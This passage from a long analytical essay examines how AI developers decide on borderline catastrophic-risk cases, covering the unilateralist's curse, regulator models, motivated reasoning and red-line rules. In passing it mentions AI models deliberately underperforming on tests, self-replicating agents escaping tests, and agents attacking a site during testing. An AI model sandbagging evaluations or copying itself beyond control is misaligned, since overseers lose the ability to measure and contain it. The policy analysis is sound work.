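In Baldava's approximation of the results, people adjusted little to the size of the group. In a group of three, participants required a clue to be about 76% reliable on average, which was almost exactly right. In a group of 40, they should have required about 96%, but the average rose only to 77%. If all 40 members used the 77% standard, the group would wrongly open box B about nine times in ten when the prize was in A, compared with less than one time in ten at the 96% standard. Increasing the prize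 from one cent to a dollar raised the average requirement by only about four percentage points.

Leading AI companies may resemble the more careful participants, since only a few can train the most capable models and their leaders know the stakes are high. That advantage could fade as more companies catch up. Responsibility may also feel different inside a company, where dozens of people contribute to a decision and none of them is solely responsible for it.

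### Institutions and mavericks

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the mathematics of the curse but argues that existing institutions often keep it under control. For example, a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later trials exist to catch the dangers. An entrepreneur can reasonably pursue an idea that most people consider worthless, since a market economy depends on people trying such ideas.

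Armstrong thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated activities and new technologies, and says future AI combines all three. Rare disasters leave little data, so people have to rely on theoretical models and can reach very different conclusions. The forecasts of AI catastrophe vary widely in the same way. Armstrong's examples also suggest that one developer's optimism would be less dangerous if there were a later check that the developer did not control.

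A stronger objection is that people who act alone have often done a lot of good. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* cites Ignaz Semmelweis, who promoted handwashing in hospitals, and Harriet Tubman, who helped people escape slavery. It argues that loyalty, punishment and the difficulty of doing anything new already hold most people back, so another reason to conform would slow progress. It adds that where people should be cautious, as with weapons technology, they already understand the harms, and well-meaning individuals cause little of the trouble.

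In an earlier version of *The Unilateralist's Curse*, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) admitted that their principle seemed to imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Church. They suggested that people may remember successful mavericks better than failed ones. They also suggested that past societies may have been so deferential that a little rashness improved them, or that humanity may have been lucky.

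The historical objection is a good reason not to apply the unilateralist's curse to every disagreement, but it is weaker for red lines. If Galileo had been wrong, other astronomers could have corrected him, but a developer's mistake may be impossible to correct once its model has started an epidemic. The objection also assumes that people already agree on the harms of weapons technology, whereas developers disagree about whether their models provide weapons uplift at all.

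Even if everyone agreed to vote, they would have to decide who could take part. Bostrom and colleagues note that a vote among those able to take a step leaves out anyone who never developed the ability because they thought the step too dangerous. For example, a vote among developers with a working self-replicating agent would exclude every company that had refused to build one, as well as the billions of people who would live with the result.

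### A regulator that cannot see what the developer believes

A government could act on behalf of those people, either by making developers pay for the harm they risk or by deciding which systems they may release. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2025) compares these approaches for a developer that is more optimistic than the rest of society, when the regulator does not know how optimistic the developer is.

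The model covers two periods. In the first, the developer can release its system to everyone or test it on a limited group. A larger test is more likely to reveal whether the system is harmful, but it exposes more people to any harm. In the second period, the developer can release the system fully or withdraw it.

The developer takes too much risk for two separate reasons. It ignores most of the harm because other people bear it, and it underrates the harm because it is too optimistic by society's standards. If v is what a user would pay for the system, N is the number of households and H is the expected harm to each household per user, the two sides release the system under these conditions:

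Society: v ≥ (N + 1) × H, using society's estimate of H

Developer: v ≥ H, using the developer's estimate of H

Society counts the harm to every household and to the developer, so H is multiplied by N + 1. The developer counts only the harm to itself. Economists usually propose correcting ignored harm with a tax equal to the damage. Such a tax leads the developer to make exactly the choices society would make, but only if the developer and society have the same estimate of H.

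Suppose a full release would earn a developer $100 million per period, which is the system's entire value to its users. If the system is dangerous, a full release does $1 billion of harm to other people per period. Society thinks there is a 20% chance that the system is dangerous, while the developer thinks the chance is 5%. Society therefore expects a full release to do $200 million of harm per period, twice the benefit, and would not allow it.

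If the developer has to pay for all the damage that occurs, it no longer ignores any of the harm. But it expects to pay only 5% of $1 billion, or $50 million, so it still expects to make $50 million and releases the system. A larger liability would help only if it outweighed the developer's optimism.

Limited liability creates a further problem. If the developer cannot pay more than the $100 million it earns, it expects to pay only $5 million. Even a developer that agreed with society's 20% estimate would expect to pay just $20 million, so it would still go ahead.

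The regulator could instead use its own estimate of the harm to charge the developer $200 million before a full release. The developer would have to pay whether or not it believed in the danger, so it would not release an untested system to everyone. Guerreiro and colleagues find that charges set in advance can produce the right decision in the second period even when the regulator doesn't know what the developer believes.

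The charges go wrong in the first period, when the developer chooses the size of its test. Suppose that the chance of a test settling whether the system is dangerous is the square root of the share of users it covers, so a test on 16% of users has a 40% chance. If the system turns out to be safe, a full release in the second period is worth $100 million. Society thinks there is an 80% chance that it is safe. For a test on a share x of users, society's expected gain in millions of dollars is

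80 × √x − 100 × x

The first term is the value of what society might learn. The second is the cost of exposing people during the test, which is $200 million of expected harm minus $100 million of benefit, scaled to the size of the test. The best choice of x is 16%.

A developer that pays the regulator's charge faces the same cost, but it thinks there is a 95% chance that the system is safe. It therefore uses 95 instead of 80 in the calculation and tests on about 23% of users. It wants a larger test because it is more confident of a profitable result.

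| Rule | Share of users exposed in the first period | Society's expected gain over both periods |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | −$200 million |
| Payment for actual damage | 100% | −$20 million |
| Charge set in advance | 23% | $15.4 million |
| Two-stage approval | 16% | $16 million |

In this example the oversized test costs society only about $0.6 million, so a charge set in advance is nearly as good as the best rule. The loss grows as the disagreement widens. If society put the chance of danger at 60% and the developer put it at zero, the developer's test would be about six times too large and would do more harm than good.

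The regulator could correct the charge if it knew what the developer believed. Raising the charge for that test from $32 million to $35 million would bring the test back to 16% of users. The regulator would have to charge $36 million if the developer were certain its system was safe, but could leave the charge at $32 million if the developer agreed with society about the risk. Every developer would therefore have a reason to pretend that it shared society's fears.

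A two-stage approval rule avoids this problem. The regulator first decides whether the developer may release the system immediately or must test it, and sets the maximum size of the test. After seeing the results, the regulator approves a full release or orders the developer to withdraw the system. In the example, the regulator would limit the test to 16% of users. The developer would prefer a larger test, so it uses the full 16%, and the regulator doesn't need to know how optimistic the developer is. The rule also works under limited liability because it doesn't depend on what the developer can pay. Financial regulators have used similar limited trials.

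Guerreiro and colleagues note that a tax could achieve the same result if it took all the revenue of any developer that departed from the approved test size. Such a tax would work much like a prohibition. They also conclude that banning only high-risk systems would not be enough, because developers would still test and release moderately risky ones too widely. On this analysis, red lines would need other rules alongside them.

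### What the approval model leaves out

The model measures the best outcome by society's beliefs, which could be wrong. If the developer's 5% estimate were correct, an immediate full release would be worth $145 million over the two periods, while the two-stage rule would produce only $46 million because an inconclusive test would keep a useful system off the market. The model can't show whose estimate is better. It assumes that each side changes its initial view only in response to test results, which is close to what happened when skeptics and concerned specialists debated AI risk for eight weeks.

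It also assumes that the developer is never more pessimistic than society. This is plausible for many companies, but a more pessimistic developer might skip useful tests, and a limit on testing can only stop a developer from testing too much.

The model has only one developer, so it contains no unilateralist's curse. A national regulator could apply the same rule to every company in its country, but this might only move the curse to governments. Bostrom and colleagues observed in 2013 that if each country decides for itself, the one that judges a step most favorably is the most likely to allow it. If the danger can cross borders, the most optimistic regulator could then set the risk for everyone.

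The most important assumption for catastrophic risks is that a release in the first period can be reversed in the second. Guerreiro and colleagues quote Sam Altman as saying in 2025 that the only appropriate way to address AI's risks is "to ship product and learn". This works when a company can withdraw a product it finds harmful, but not when it has published the weights or an agent has copied itself to other people's computers. Harm can also occur before a model is released, as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test.

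Suppose the dangerous system in the example could escape from even the smallest test and would then do its full harm in both periods. The expected harm to society from any test would be $400 million, while the benefits would be at most $200 million. The regulator should forbid even a small test until the developer can study the system without letting it escape.

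## Does self-interest bend how developers judge borderline cases?

In the models of the last section, an overoptimistic developer makes an honest mistake. Real developers can also lose money if they find that a model is dangerous. This can lead to motivated reasoning, which means weighing evidence in a way that favors the conclusion one wants, usually without noticing.

A small bias matters most in a borderline case, where test results neither clearly meet a threshold nor clearly fall short of it. In the earlier example with no penalty, a developer crossed the line if it put the chance of catastrophe below 1%. If the prospect of profit leads developers to lower their estimates by a fifth, one whose unbiased estimate would be 5% arrives at 4% and still holds back, but one whose unbiased estimate would be 1.2% arrives at 0.96% and goes ahead.

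### Believing what one can justify

The psychologist Ziva Kunda argued in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990) that people reach the conclusions they want only as far as they can justify them. They search their memories for facts and rules that support the conclusion, sometimes combine these into a new theory, and accept the conclusion if the resulting argument would persuade a neutral observer. They feel objective because they don't notice that wanting a different conclusion would have brought different facts to mind.

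In a 1987 experiment by Kunda, people read an article claiming that caffeine could give women a serious disease. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found the article less convincing than women who consumed little. Men, who had nothing to fear from the disease, showed no such difference.

On this account, even a reluctant developer would have to accept that its model is dangerous if the test results were overwhelming, but it could use mixed results to justify calling the model either dangerous or safe.

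Wanting to be accurate can reduce bias. Kunda reviewed experiments in which people who expected to justify their judgments to others thought more carefully and relied less on first impressions. But in Philip Tetlock's experiments, expecting to justify a judgment helped only if people were told before they saw the evidence. Telling them afterward, just before they gave their judgment, made no difference. If the same is true of AI companies, a duty to explain a release decision will do little good unless it is in place before the test results arrive.

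Psychologists have disputed research on motivated reasoning since the 1970s, because people often already believe what they want to be true. An engineer who dismisses a worrying result may be protecting a product launch, or may remember ten earlier false alarms. It can even be reasonable to check a surprising result more carefully than an expected one. *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025) concludes that after decades of work, researchers still struggle to distinguish the effects of motives from those of prior beliefs.

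A 2024 experiment by Celniker and Ditto is the most useful attempt Hutmacher and colleagues describe to separate the effects of people's prior beliefs and wishes. Participants reported whether they thought a policy worked and, separately, whether they supported it. They then rated the methods of a made-up study of the policy, with only some of them knowing its results. Both their prior beliefs and their wishes biased the ratings. Hutmacher and colleagues point out that even this design can't fully separate the two, since people may hold a belief because they wanted it to be true.

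### The same file, read from two sides

Experiments on lawsuits avoid part of this problem by assigning people an interest at random. The economists Linda Babcock and George Loewenstein, with several colleagues, made one person in each pair the plaintiff and the other the defendant in a dispute over a motorcycle accident. Both read the same 27 pages of evidence, then guessed how much a judge had awarded after reading it, and earned a reward if they came close. In a series of these experiments, the plaintiffs' guesses were on average almost twice as high as the defendants'.

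Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, tested a remedy on 98 business students. The students had half an hour to settle the case and paid legal fees for every five minutes of delay. Without the remedy, the plaintiff's guess exceeded the defendant's by an average of $21,783, and 35% of pairs failed to settle. Among pairs who first had to list the weaknesses in their own case, the average gap was $4,676, and 4% failed to settle.

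Simply warning people about the bias had no effect in the team's earlier work. Participants expected their opponents to be biased but seemed to think they themselves were immune. An AI company could likewise accept that the industry is prone to wishful thinking but make an exception for itself.

The effect is probably smaller than these figures suggest. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated a 1995 version of the experiment that compared people who learned their side before reading the file with people who learned it afterward. As in the original, people who knew their side before reading settled less often, but the difference was much smaller. One of their analyses favored the hypothesis of no effect, although they consider the replication a success.

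Some evidence also comes from outside the laboratory. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews a study of pay negotiations between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania. When researchers asked each side which districts were comparable to its own, the unions tended to name better-paid districts than the boards did. An AI developer makes a similar choice when it decides which earlier model or group of people to compare its new model with.

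### People whose job is to be impartial

Auditors may be a closer comparison than negotiators because, like a company's safety evaluators, they are supposed to be neutral. Investors rely on an auditor to be independent, even though the auditor is paid by the company it audits and can be replaced by it. After the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, argued that most of the professionals involved had not knowingly compromised their judgment for gain. They described how conflicts of interest can compromise people gradually and without their awareness, a process they called "moral seduction".

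In one experiment, 139 professional auditors judged five ambiguous accounting problems. Half imagined that the company whose accounts they were judging had hired them, and the other half imagined that a firm doing business with that company had hired them. The first group was about 30% more likely to approve the accounts.

Self-interest may bias what people believe as well as what they say. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) compared what participants said publicly with private judgments for which they had a clear incentive to be objective. The private judgments were biased in the same direction, which suggests that the participants believed what they had said. If so, a company can't prevent the bias merely by hiring honest people.

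Experts who rate danger for a living show a similar pattern. *More Than a Feelin'*, an article on civil lawsuits, describes an experiment in which psychologists who believed the prosecution had hired them gave offenders higher risk scores than those who believed they were working for the defense, although both groups had the same facts. Daniel Murrie and colleagues, who published the experiment in 2013, found a larger difference on the scoring tool that left more to the expert's judgment. Stark and Milyavsky, whose own study involved 468 law students, note that earlier research found self-serving views of fairness among both lawyers and law students.

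A company can also change whose judgment counts. Moore and Loewenstein (2004) describe how the Professional Standards Group at the accounting firm Arthur Andersen lost influence as the firm's salesmen gained it. This shift could make the firm's decisions more lenient even if nobody in the standards group changed their mind.

These comparisons are limited in an important way, because AI researchers who approve a catastrophic model could die along with everyone else, whereas auditors who approve bad accounts may lose their careers. The researchers therefore have a stronger personal reason to get the answer right, but only if they already think such a catastrophe is possible.

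### How denial can spread

In *Groupthink* (2013), the economist Roland Bénabou models how a whole organization might ignore bad news. In the model, people working on a shared project can either face a warning or put it out of mind. Facing it helps them avoid mistakes but also means living with the expectation of a bad outcome. The more their colleagues ignore the warning and press on, the worse that outcome becomes, and the more unpleasant the warning is to face.

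A simplified version of Bénabou's model shows how denial can reinforce itself. Suppose that facing the truth saves each person from mistakes worth 10 units, but each colleague in denial adds 3 units of dread for anyone who faces it. With three colleagues in denial, the dread is 9, so facing the truth is still better. With four, it is 12, so a fifth person looks away too. A group of ten could therefore end up all facing the problem or all ignoring it, depending on how many were in denial at the start. Bénabou calls the second outcome "mutually assured delusion". It arises only when other people's denial makes things worse. If their optimism helps the project, bad news becomes easier to face.

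AI development seems to meet this condition, and people who fear extinction can't escape the danger by changing jobs. But the model doesn't show that any AI company actually works this way. Hutmacher and colleagues doubt that the field has defined its concepts clearly enough for such formal models to succeed. In September, Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger publicly described the dangers of work that they or their colleagues were doing, which also fits the model poorly. Coxon had to resign first, though, and every worried employee who leaves makes the remaining group a little more confident.

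### Where interest can enter an AI risk decision

No published experiment appears to have tested AI company staff the way Babcock tested plaintiffs or Moore tested auditors. The public record covers a small number of decisions, mostly described in the companies' own words. It is easier to show where bias could have entered those decisions than that it did.

| Step | A choice that makes the danger look smaller | A choice that makes it look larger |
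|---|---|---|
| Choosing the tests | Require the whole task, against realistic defenses | Test single steps in an undefended setting |
| Drawing out the ability | Allow a few attempts with simple tools | Allow many attempts with strong tools and no refusals |
| Setting the pass mark | Count only help that nobody else offers | Count any measurable help |
| Reading a mixed result | Recheck the worrying answers | Recheck the reassuring answers |
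| Comparing with rivals | Count only the risk added to what is already on the market | Count all the help the model gives |

A careful person could defend every choice in the table, which leaves room for motivated reasoning, and small effects add up. Suppose a fair test would give a model a score of 60 against a pass mark of 50. If the choice of tests lowers the score by 10% and weak tools lower it by another 10%, the model scores 48.6 and stays under the mark. The effects can also work in reverse, so that a model with a fair score of 45 reaches about 54.5 if each choice raises the score by 10%.

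Rivals' releases give developers another reason to relax their safeguards. OpenAI's April 2025 safety framework allows it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised first to confirm that the risks had changed, to announce the adjustment, to check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and to keep its own safeguards more protective. Anthropic's policy from the same period similarly allowed it to lower its safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent protection, on the grounds that Anthropic would then be adding little to the risk. In that case, Anthropic would publicly acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

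A developer can be right to relax its rules after a rival releases a comparable model. If anyone can already download a model that helps make a pathogen, withholding a similar one achieves little. But the developer that would profit from relaxing its rules also decides whether the rival's model is comparable, how dangerous it is, and how little risk its own release would add. Several companies could each add a small risk in turn. Clauses that allow this also extend the unilateralist's curse, because the most optimistic developer may lead others to lower their safeguards as well as releasing its own system.

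### Three decisions

Anthropic faced a borderline case in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It had not established that the model passed its threshold for biological and chemical weapons, but it could no longer clearly rule this out, as it had for every earlier model, so it applied its stricter ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution. OpenAI made a similar decision two months later about ChatGPT Agent, a version of its chatbot that could use a computer. It had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it treated the system's biological and chemical capability as "High".

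In both cases, wrongly concluding that the system was below the threshold would have saved the company money and trouble. The new safeguards included filters that used computing power and sometimes blocked legitimate questions. Both companies chose the more expensive answer, which is evidence that self-interest does not always decide these cases.

This evidence is limited, though, because the precaution required fairly little sacrifice. The filters affected a narrow range of topics, and both companies released their products without waiting for the uncertainty to be resolved. They also gained a reputation for caution. It would be a much harder test if a company had to withhold its best model for a year while competitors sold theirs.

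In February 2026, Anthropic had to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 met the threshold of being able to replace an entry-level researcher at the company, and its decision favored the company. The model had reached the top of most of the automated tests, so those tests could no longer rule this out. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff. It asked them whether the model, with better supporting tools, was more likely than not to be able to replace such a researcher within three months.

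Eleven said this was unlikely, three said it was likely and two said the model could already do it. Anthropic then went back to the five who hadn't said it was unlikely. Some of their other answers seemed inconsistent with those views, such as doubts that the model could handle a week-long task even with help. All five had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or, on reflection, became more pessimistic about the model's abilities. Anthropic concluded that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold.

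It was reasonable to query inconsistent answers, but Anthropic did not report querying the other 11 in the same way, and checking only the yes answers could only lower the number of yeses. If one in ten of the reassuring answers had also been a slip, the follow-up would have missed about one person who would have said yes on reflection. Even if the true count was zero out of 16, and the 16 had been a random sample, the result would be compatible with up to about 17% of similar staff thinking the model met the threshold.

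The choice of whom to ask may also have affected the result. For the previous model, Anthropic surveyed heavy Claude users. This time, it deliberately included staff from general research channels and infrastructure roles. Heavy users may be too enthusiastic, which would make the wider sample an improvement, or they may know better what the model can do. Everyone surveyed worked for the company that wanted to release the model.

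Anthropic published the breakdown of the answers and its reason for the follow-up, so outsiders could criticize both. It also wrote that it expected such judgments to become much more ambiguous. The survey mattered less because Anthropic had already promised a sabotage risk report for models clearly more capable than the one before. Anthropic also later concluded that Mythos Preview had probably crossed the weapons threshold, which was less convenient for the company.

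Time pressure is another concern. Anthropic's staff, in a hurry, used Opus 4.6 to debug the software for its own evaluations and fix problems. The company did not consider this a significant risk. Kunda cites experiments in which haste made people rely more on first impressions and stereotypes, which are different from self-serving biases. But a rushed team also has less time to look for evidence against a conclusion its members would like to be true.

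### Critics of the frameworks

The most detailed criticism of how companies judge these cases is *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* (2025), by Collman, Rogero and Brewer of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit known for its warnings about superintelligence. The paper reviewed the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. None of the frameworks stated how much remaining risk the company would accept, or set out a process for estimating the total risk with and without safeguards.

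They argue that the frameworks treat a test result as a measure of what a model can do, when it shows only the minimum. A model may fail because the testers used poor tools or because it deliberately underperformed. Under its 2023 framework, OpenAI could investigate a worrying result and overrule it if it proved to be a false alarm, but had no comparable way to discover that a reassuring result was wrong. The framework's rules therefore contained the same imbalance as Anthropic's survey.

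Collman and colleagues also criticize Anthropic's omissions. The company promised a compelling case that it was not overlooking any substantial threat, but it excluded highly persuasive AI because it did not understand the risk well enough. It had also dropped a promise to arrange its finances so that it could afford a pause in training. Collman and colleagues suspect that an honest estimate of the risk would discourage investors and alarm policymakers, which gives every company a reason not to produce one.

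They list motivated reasoning as one possible cause, alongside honest mistakes, habit and cynicism, and say they can only guess at the mixture. Their evidence can't settle the question, because an unbiased company might also omit numbers that it had no reliable way to calculate. They also have strong views themselves. They think disaster is the most likely result of building superintelligence, and they expected the companies' reasons for optimism to be weak even before seeing them.

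Other critics go further and argue that developers have already crossed several of the lines people proposed a few years ago. In their account, everyone expected that when a dangerous capability appeared, people would notice and something would change. Instead, a company releases a model with the capability, and people then argue about whether the definition covered it. These critics think that each time developers cross a line without consequence, the next one becomes easier to ignore.

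This pattern fits motivated reasoning, but it also has an innocent explanation. AI systems improve through many small steps and are much better at some tasks than others, so a model can do extremely well on a test long before it poses the danger the test was meant to detect. A developer that revises its threshold at that point may be correcting a bad test. But a biased developer would do the same thing and give the same reason. It would be stronger evidence against bias if a company ever found that its old threshold had been too lenient and tightened it shortly before a major release.

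Developers have mostly answered such criticism with disclosure and promises of outside scrutiny. At a conference in September 2026, Amodei compared the OpenAI breach to a brake failure at a rival carmaker, which should prompt every manufacturer to examine its own record. He reportedly said he was sure Anthropic was not perfect and that it had committed to bringing in independent evaluators. That is closer to listing one's own weaknesses, which helped Babcock's litigants, than to a general warning about bias, which didn't help them.

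A developer asked to put a number on the risk could repeat Amodei's objection that it depends on what people do next. But Collman and colleagues ask for estimates before and after safeguards, which would show how much a company's optimism depends on safeguards it has yet to build. They accept that critics would attack any figures the companies published, and think the purpose of publishing them is to allow that criticism.

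### When alarm pays

Self-interest can also give developers a reason to exaggerate a danger. Two days after Amodei's essay, Michael Burry, an investor famous for betting against overvalued markets, called the talk of slowing down self-serving. According to 母, he argued that language models will never become general AI, so there is nothing to slow, and that a slowdown would protect the leading companies from fast-approaching competition. He also argued that companies preparing to sell shares need hype, and that claiming to be dangerously powerful is a form of hype. Finally, he said the warnings provide cover for a loss of growth that the companies cannot control, since their stock market listings seemed to be slipping.

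The evidence on share sales is mixed. In September, Altman said that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because of its concerns about safety. A company trying to profit from hype would be unlikely to delay a listing, but the decision fits Burry's fourth claim, that safety is an excuse for delay. Fortune reported in October that Anthropic had filed to go public. If going public shows that the warnings were advertising and staying private shows that they were an excuse, no decision about a listing could count against the charge of self-interest.

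Others focus on market position. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the financial data company PitchBook, said that the leading companies were building "a wall or a moat" and using safety as the reason, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic and OpenAI seek to shape how AI's controlled* (2026). If investors and chip suppliers see the biggest companies as the safest partners, smaller ones will find it harder to raise money and buy computing power. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump, has blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for calls to slow down. In December, Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* that he had also called Amodei's November legislative proposals "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes rules to suit itself.

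Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press that talk of existential risk draws attention away from dangers that already exist, including military AI systems that are killing people. The story, carried in ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), adds that existential risk is a more comfortable subject for the companies than data centers, surveillance or their own hacking incidents. Anthropic answered that it had been calling for regulation for several years. OpenAI pointed out that it had recently paused training of its most advanced models.

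OpenAI's pause is stronger evidence than its statements, because pausing meant giving something up. Anthropic's long record makes it less likely that the company invented its fears for a share sale, though it has been competing for investment and staff throughout. Its spending suggests confidence in rapid growth. It had reportedly agreed computing deals worth $517 billion over 11 months, and some observers reportedly thought a slower pace might improve its finances by reducing such costs.

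People who accuse developers of self-interest have interests of their own. An investor who bets against AI companies gains if people stop believing in their products, and a venture capitalist may lose money if regulation slows the industry. These interests don't make their arguments wrong. A warning can be true even if the people giving it profit from it.

Hutmacher and colleagues suggest that motivated reasoning is strongest when a belief is central to a person's identity, so identity may matter more here than money. People who have devoted their careers to AI safety would find it painful to learn that the danger was small. For an alarmed developer, the most convenient position is that AI is extremely dangerous but the world is safer if their company builds it. The first belief attracts people who care about safety, and the second allows them to keep building.

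Many people at an AI company could have good reasons to believe both that AI is dangerous and that their company should keep building it. If a responsible developer stopped, it might leave the field to less careful ones. But the leaders of almost every company probably think their own is more responsible than average, and they can't all be right. Collman and colleagues complain that Anthropic has never published an estimate of the risk it creates alongside the risk it prevents. Motivated reasoning at a developer worried about catastrophic risk would be more likely to affect that comparison than its warnings about AI in general.

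Hubinger's statement is harder to explain by self-interest. A senior employee who says the company has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence endorses the first belief but undermines the second. Statements that go against the speaker's interests on both counts deserve more weight than those that serve either one.

### Telling bias from honest disagreement

One way to detect bias is to have developers record, before a test, what score they expect, which result would change their decision, and what they would do next. Outsiders would then know if a company raised the pass mark after seeing a score. The Active Site laboratory trial shows how useful such forecasts can be. Virologists had recorded much higher forecasts beforehand, so they could not later claim to have expected so few novices to succeed. The virologists, who were not selling the models, had erred on the side of alarm.

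Blind grading would help separate wishes from beliefs. Outside experts and the companies' own staff could grade the results of several companies' models without knowing which company had made each one. If staff were more lenient than outsiders about every company's models, they might hold more optimistic beliefs. If they became more lenient only when they learned that a model was their own, self-interest or loyalty would be the more likely cause. Staff could also rate the quality of a test before learning its result, as Celniker and Ditto's participants did.

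Another check is whether the borderline judgments that later evidence showed to be wrong mostly favored the company. Honest mistakes should sometimes help it and sometimes hurt it. If ten such mistakes were each equally likely to go either way, the chance that nine or more would favor the company would be about 1%.

Even a long series of mistakes in a company's favor would not prove motivated reasoning, because weak testing tends to underestimate what models can do, whoever runs it. To detect bias, the company's errors would have to be compared with those of independent evaluators using similar methods, to see whether both erred in the same direction. Nobody could make this comparison properly at present, because companies have published only a few borderline decisions, and the right answer is still unknown for most of them. If nobody misuses a model that a company wrongly judged safe, the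 company may also never discover its mistake.

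## What rule could bind a developer who does not believe in the danger?

Outsiders cannot yet tell whether a developer that plays down a danger is biased or just disagrees, so a useful rule has to work in either case. One proposal is the if-then commitment, a promise to take stated precautions if a stated capability appears. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, argued for it in a 2024 essay for the Carnegie Endowment. People can sign such a commitment without agreeing on forecasts, because those who think a dangerous capability is imminent expect the precautions to follow soon, while those who think it is very distant expect to do little more than run tests.

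Karnofsky's main example is a rule for models that could help a malicious person make and release a catastrophic weapon. The rule applies if a model's advice could give someone with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no special expertise, a substantial chance of success, such as more than 10%. The developer may then offer the model only in ways that reliably keep the advice from a determined user, and must store the weights where terrorists would be very unlikely to get them. A developer that can't meet these terms should not release the model or even keep it.

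### What a skeptic would be agreeing to

Suppose a skeptical developer expects the tests to cost $5 million per model. It puts the chance that its next model really meets the condition at 1% and the chance of a false alarm at 4%. Any alarm would delay the product, at a cost of $400 million. The developer's expected cost of keeping the promise is

$5m + (1% + 4%) × $400m = $25m

The tests account for only a fifth of this cost, and false alarms account for $16 million. Karnofsky's bargain is therefore cheap for a skeptic only if the tests rarely raise false alarms.

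A safety margin makes a red line more expensive for a developer who doubts the danger. Nobody can run the ideal experiment, asking novices to build and release a real weapon, so developers use easier tests that can show only that a model is still far from the danger. Karnofsky suggests leaving a margin, so that precautions start when tests suggest the capability is near. An alarmed developer would insist on one. If the margin raises the chance of a false alarm to 19%, the skeptic's expected cost rises to $85 million.

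A skeptic also has to consider that its promise could become law. Karnofsky hoped that regulators would treat voluntary commitments as prototypes and turn the practical ones into law within a few years. A company that signs because it expects never to meet the condition may be helping to write a law that its competitors, or a more cautious government, will later use against it.

An agreement to take expensive precautions once AI systems can replicate themselves works only for skeptics who doubt that the danger is near. A developer that expects escaped copies to be a nuisance has no reason to agree. One that trusts its own monitoring can agree and then say that it has already taken the precautions.

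Many of these burdens disappear if the developer judges its own results, because it can dismiss any alarm it considers false. A skeptic can therefore easily sign a voluntary commitment, but the commitment restrains it very little. Karnofsky does not expect voluntary promises to stop companies from racing toward large commercial opportunities, and thinks governments should eventually impose stricter rules on developers than developers would impose on themselves.

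### A number or a judgment

A rule can take effect when a test produces a specified result or when someone judges the risk to be too high. Stuart Russell compares the two in an essay reproduced in the blog post *Red Lines*. A computer can detect violations only if the rule defines them exactly, and an exact definition may miss behavior that any reasonable person would call a violation.

Russell thinks simple attempts at self-replication are fairly easy to define and detect, and would ban failed attempts as well as successful ones. A system that persuaded people to copy it would be harder to catch. For weapons advice, Russell suggests asking whether a reasonable person would say the conversation left the user more able to deploy a weapon. But a user could spread the questions over several chatbots so that no single conversation broke the rule.

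A skeptical developer can exploit an exact trigger by staying just below it, or by building something equally dangerous that the definition doesn't mention. For example, a ban on copying weights to outside computers would not cover agents that run unnoticed on the developer's own machines. An overcautious official has little room to stretch an exact trigger, although whoever chose the number may have set it too low. If the trigger is instead a judgment such as "substantial risk", the skeptic can dispute the word "substantial" almost indefinitely, and the official can find such risk in nearly any capable model.

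The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* reports that experts who met in London in December 2025 thought any threshold for self-improving AI would be contentious, because AI already helps to build AI and there is no natural point at which to stop. In the discussion of psychological manipulation, several warned that regulators might never act if they waited for the quantifiable evidence that companies wanted.

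A rule could use a measured result to determine when a developer has to answer for its system, and human judgment to determine whether the answer is good enough. The developer can't dispute the measurement, and a bad number does less harm because it doesn't determine the outcome by itself.

### One result, two judges

Suppose a rule forbids releasing any system that copies itself to another computer and keeps the copy running for a day, without human help, in more than 5% of test runs. A developer tests its new model 40 times. The model refuses in 10 runs and produces a lasting copy in three. During one of those three runs, an engineer restarts a crashed test server.

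A skeptical developer can keep all 40 runs and count both the refusals and the run in which the engineer helped as failures. That leaves two successes in 40 runs, or exactly 5%, which is within the limit. An outside evaluator can drop the refusals, because users may find ways around them, and count the run with the engineer as a success, after deciding that restarting the server had nothing to do with the copying. That gives three successes in 30 runs, or 10%.

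| Who judges | Skeptical developer | Alarmed developer |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Counts 5% and releases | Counts 10% and holds back |
| An outside body that counts 10% | Must hold back | Must hold back |
| An outside body that counts 5% | May release | May release, but probably won't |

If each developer judges the risk of its own system, the rule stops only those that would have stopped anyway. A strict outside body also stops developers who do not believe in the danger, though a lenient one stops nobody. The outcome then depends on the outside body's beliefs, but at least the most optimistic developer no longer decides for everyone.

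Choosing who runs the test raises similar problems. The developer knows its model best but may use weak tools or allow few attempts, whether or not out of self-interest. An overcautious outsider could allow unlimited attempts against an undefended network and call the result realistic. Publishing the procedure before the test would limit both problems. Participants at the London meeting suggested that developers could also file tamper-proof statements of their systems' abilities and limits before release.

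An outside body may also depend on the company it is supposed to check. The critic in *Red Lines* says that the US aviation regulator, chronically short of staff, could appoint a planemaker's own employees as inspectors, and that hundreds of people died after Boeing flouted the rules on its 737 MAX. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) thinks that because there are only about five leading US developers, a government could test their models itself, perhaps faster and more independently than a new industry of private assessors could.

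### Who has to prove it, and what happens meanwhile

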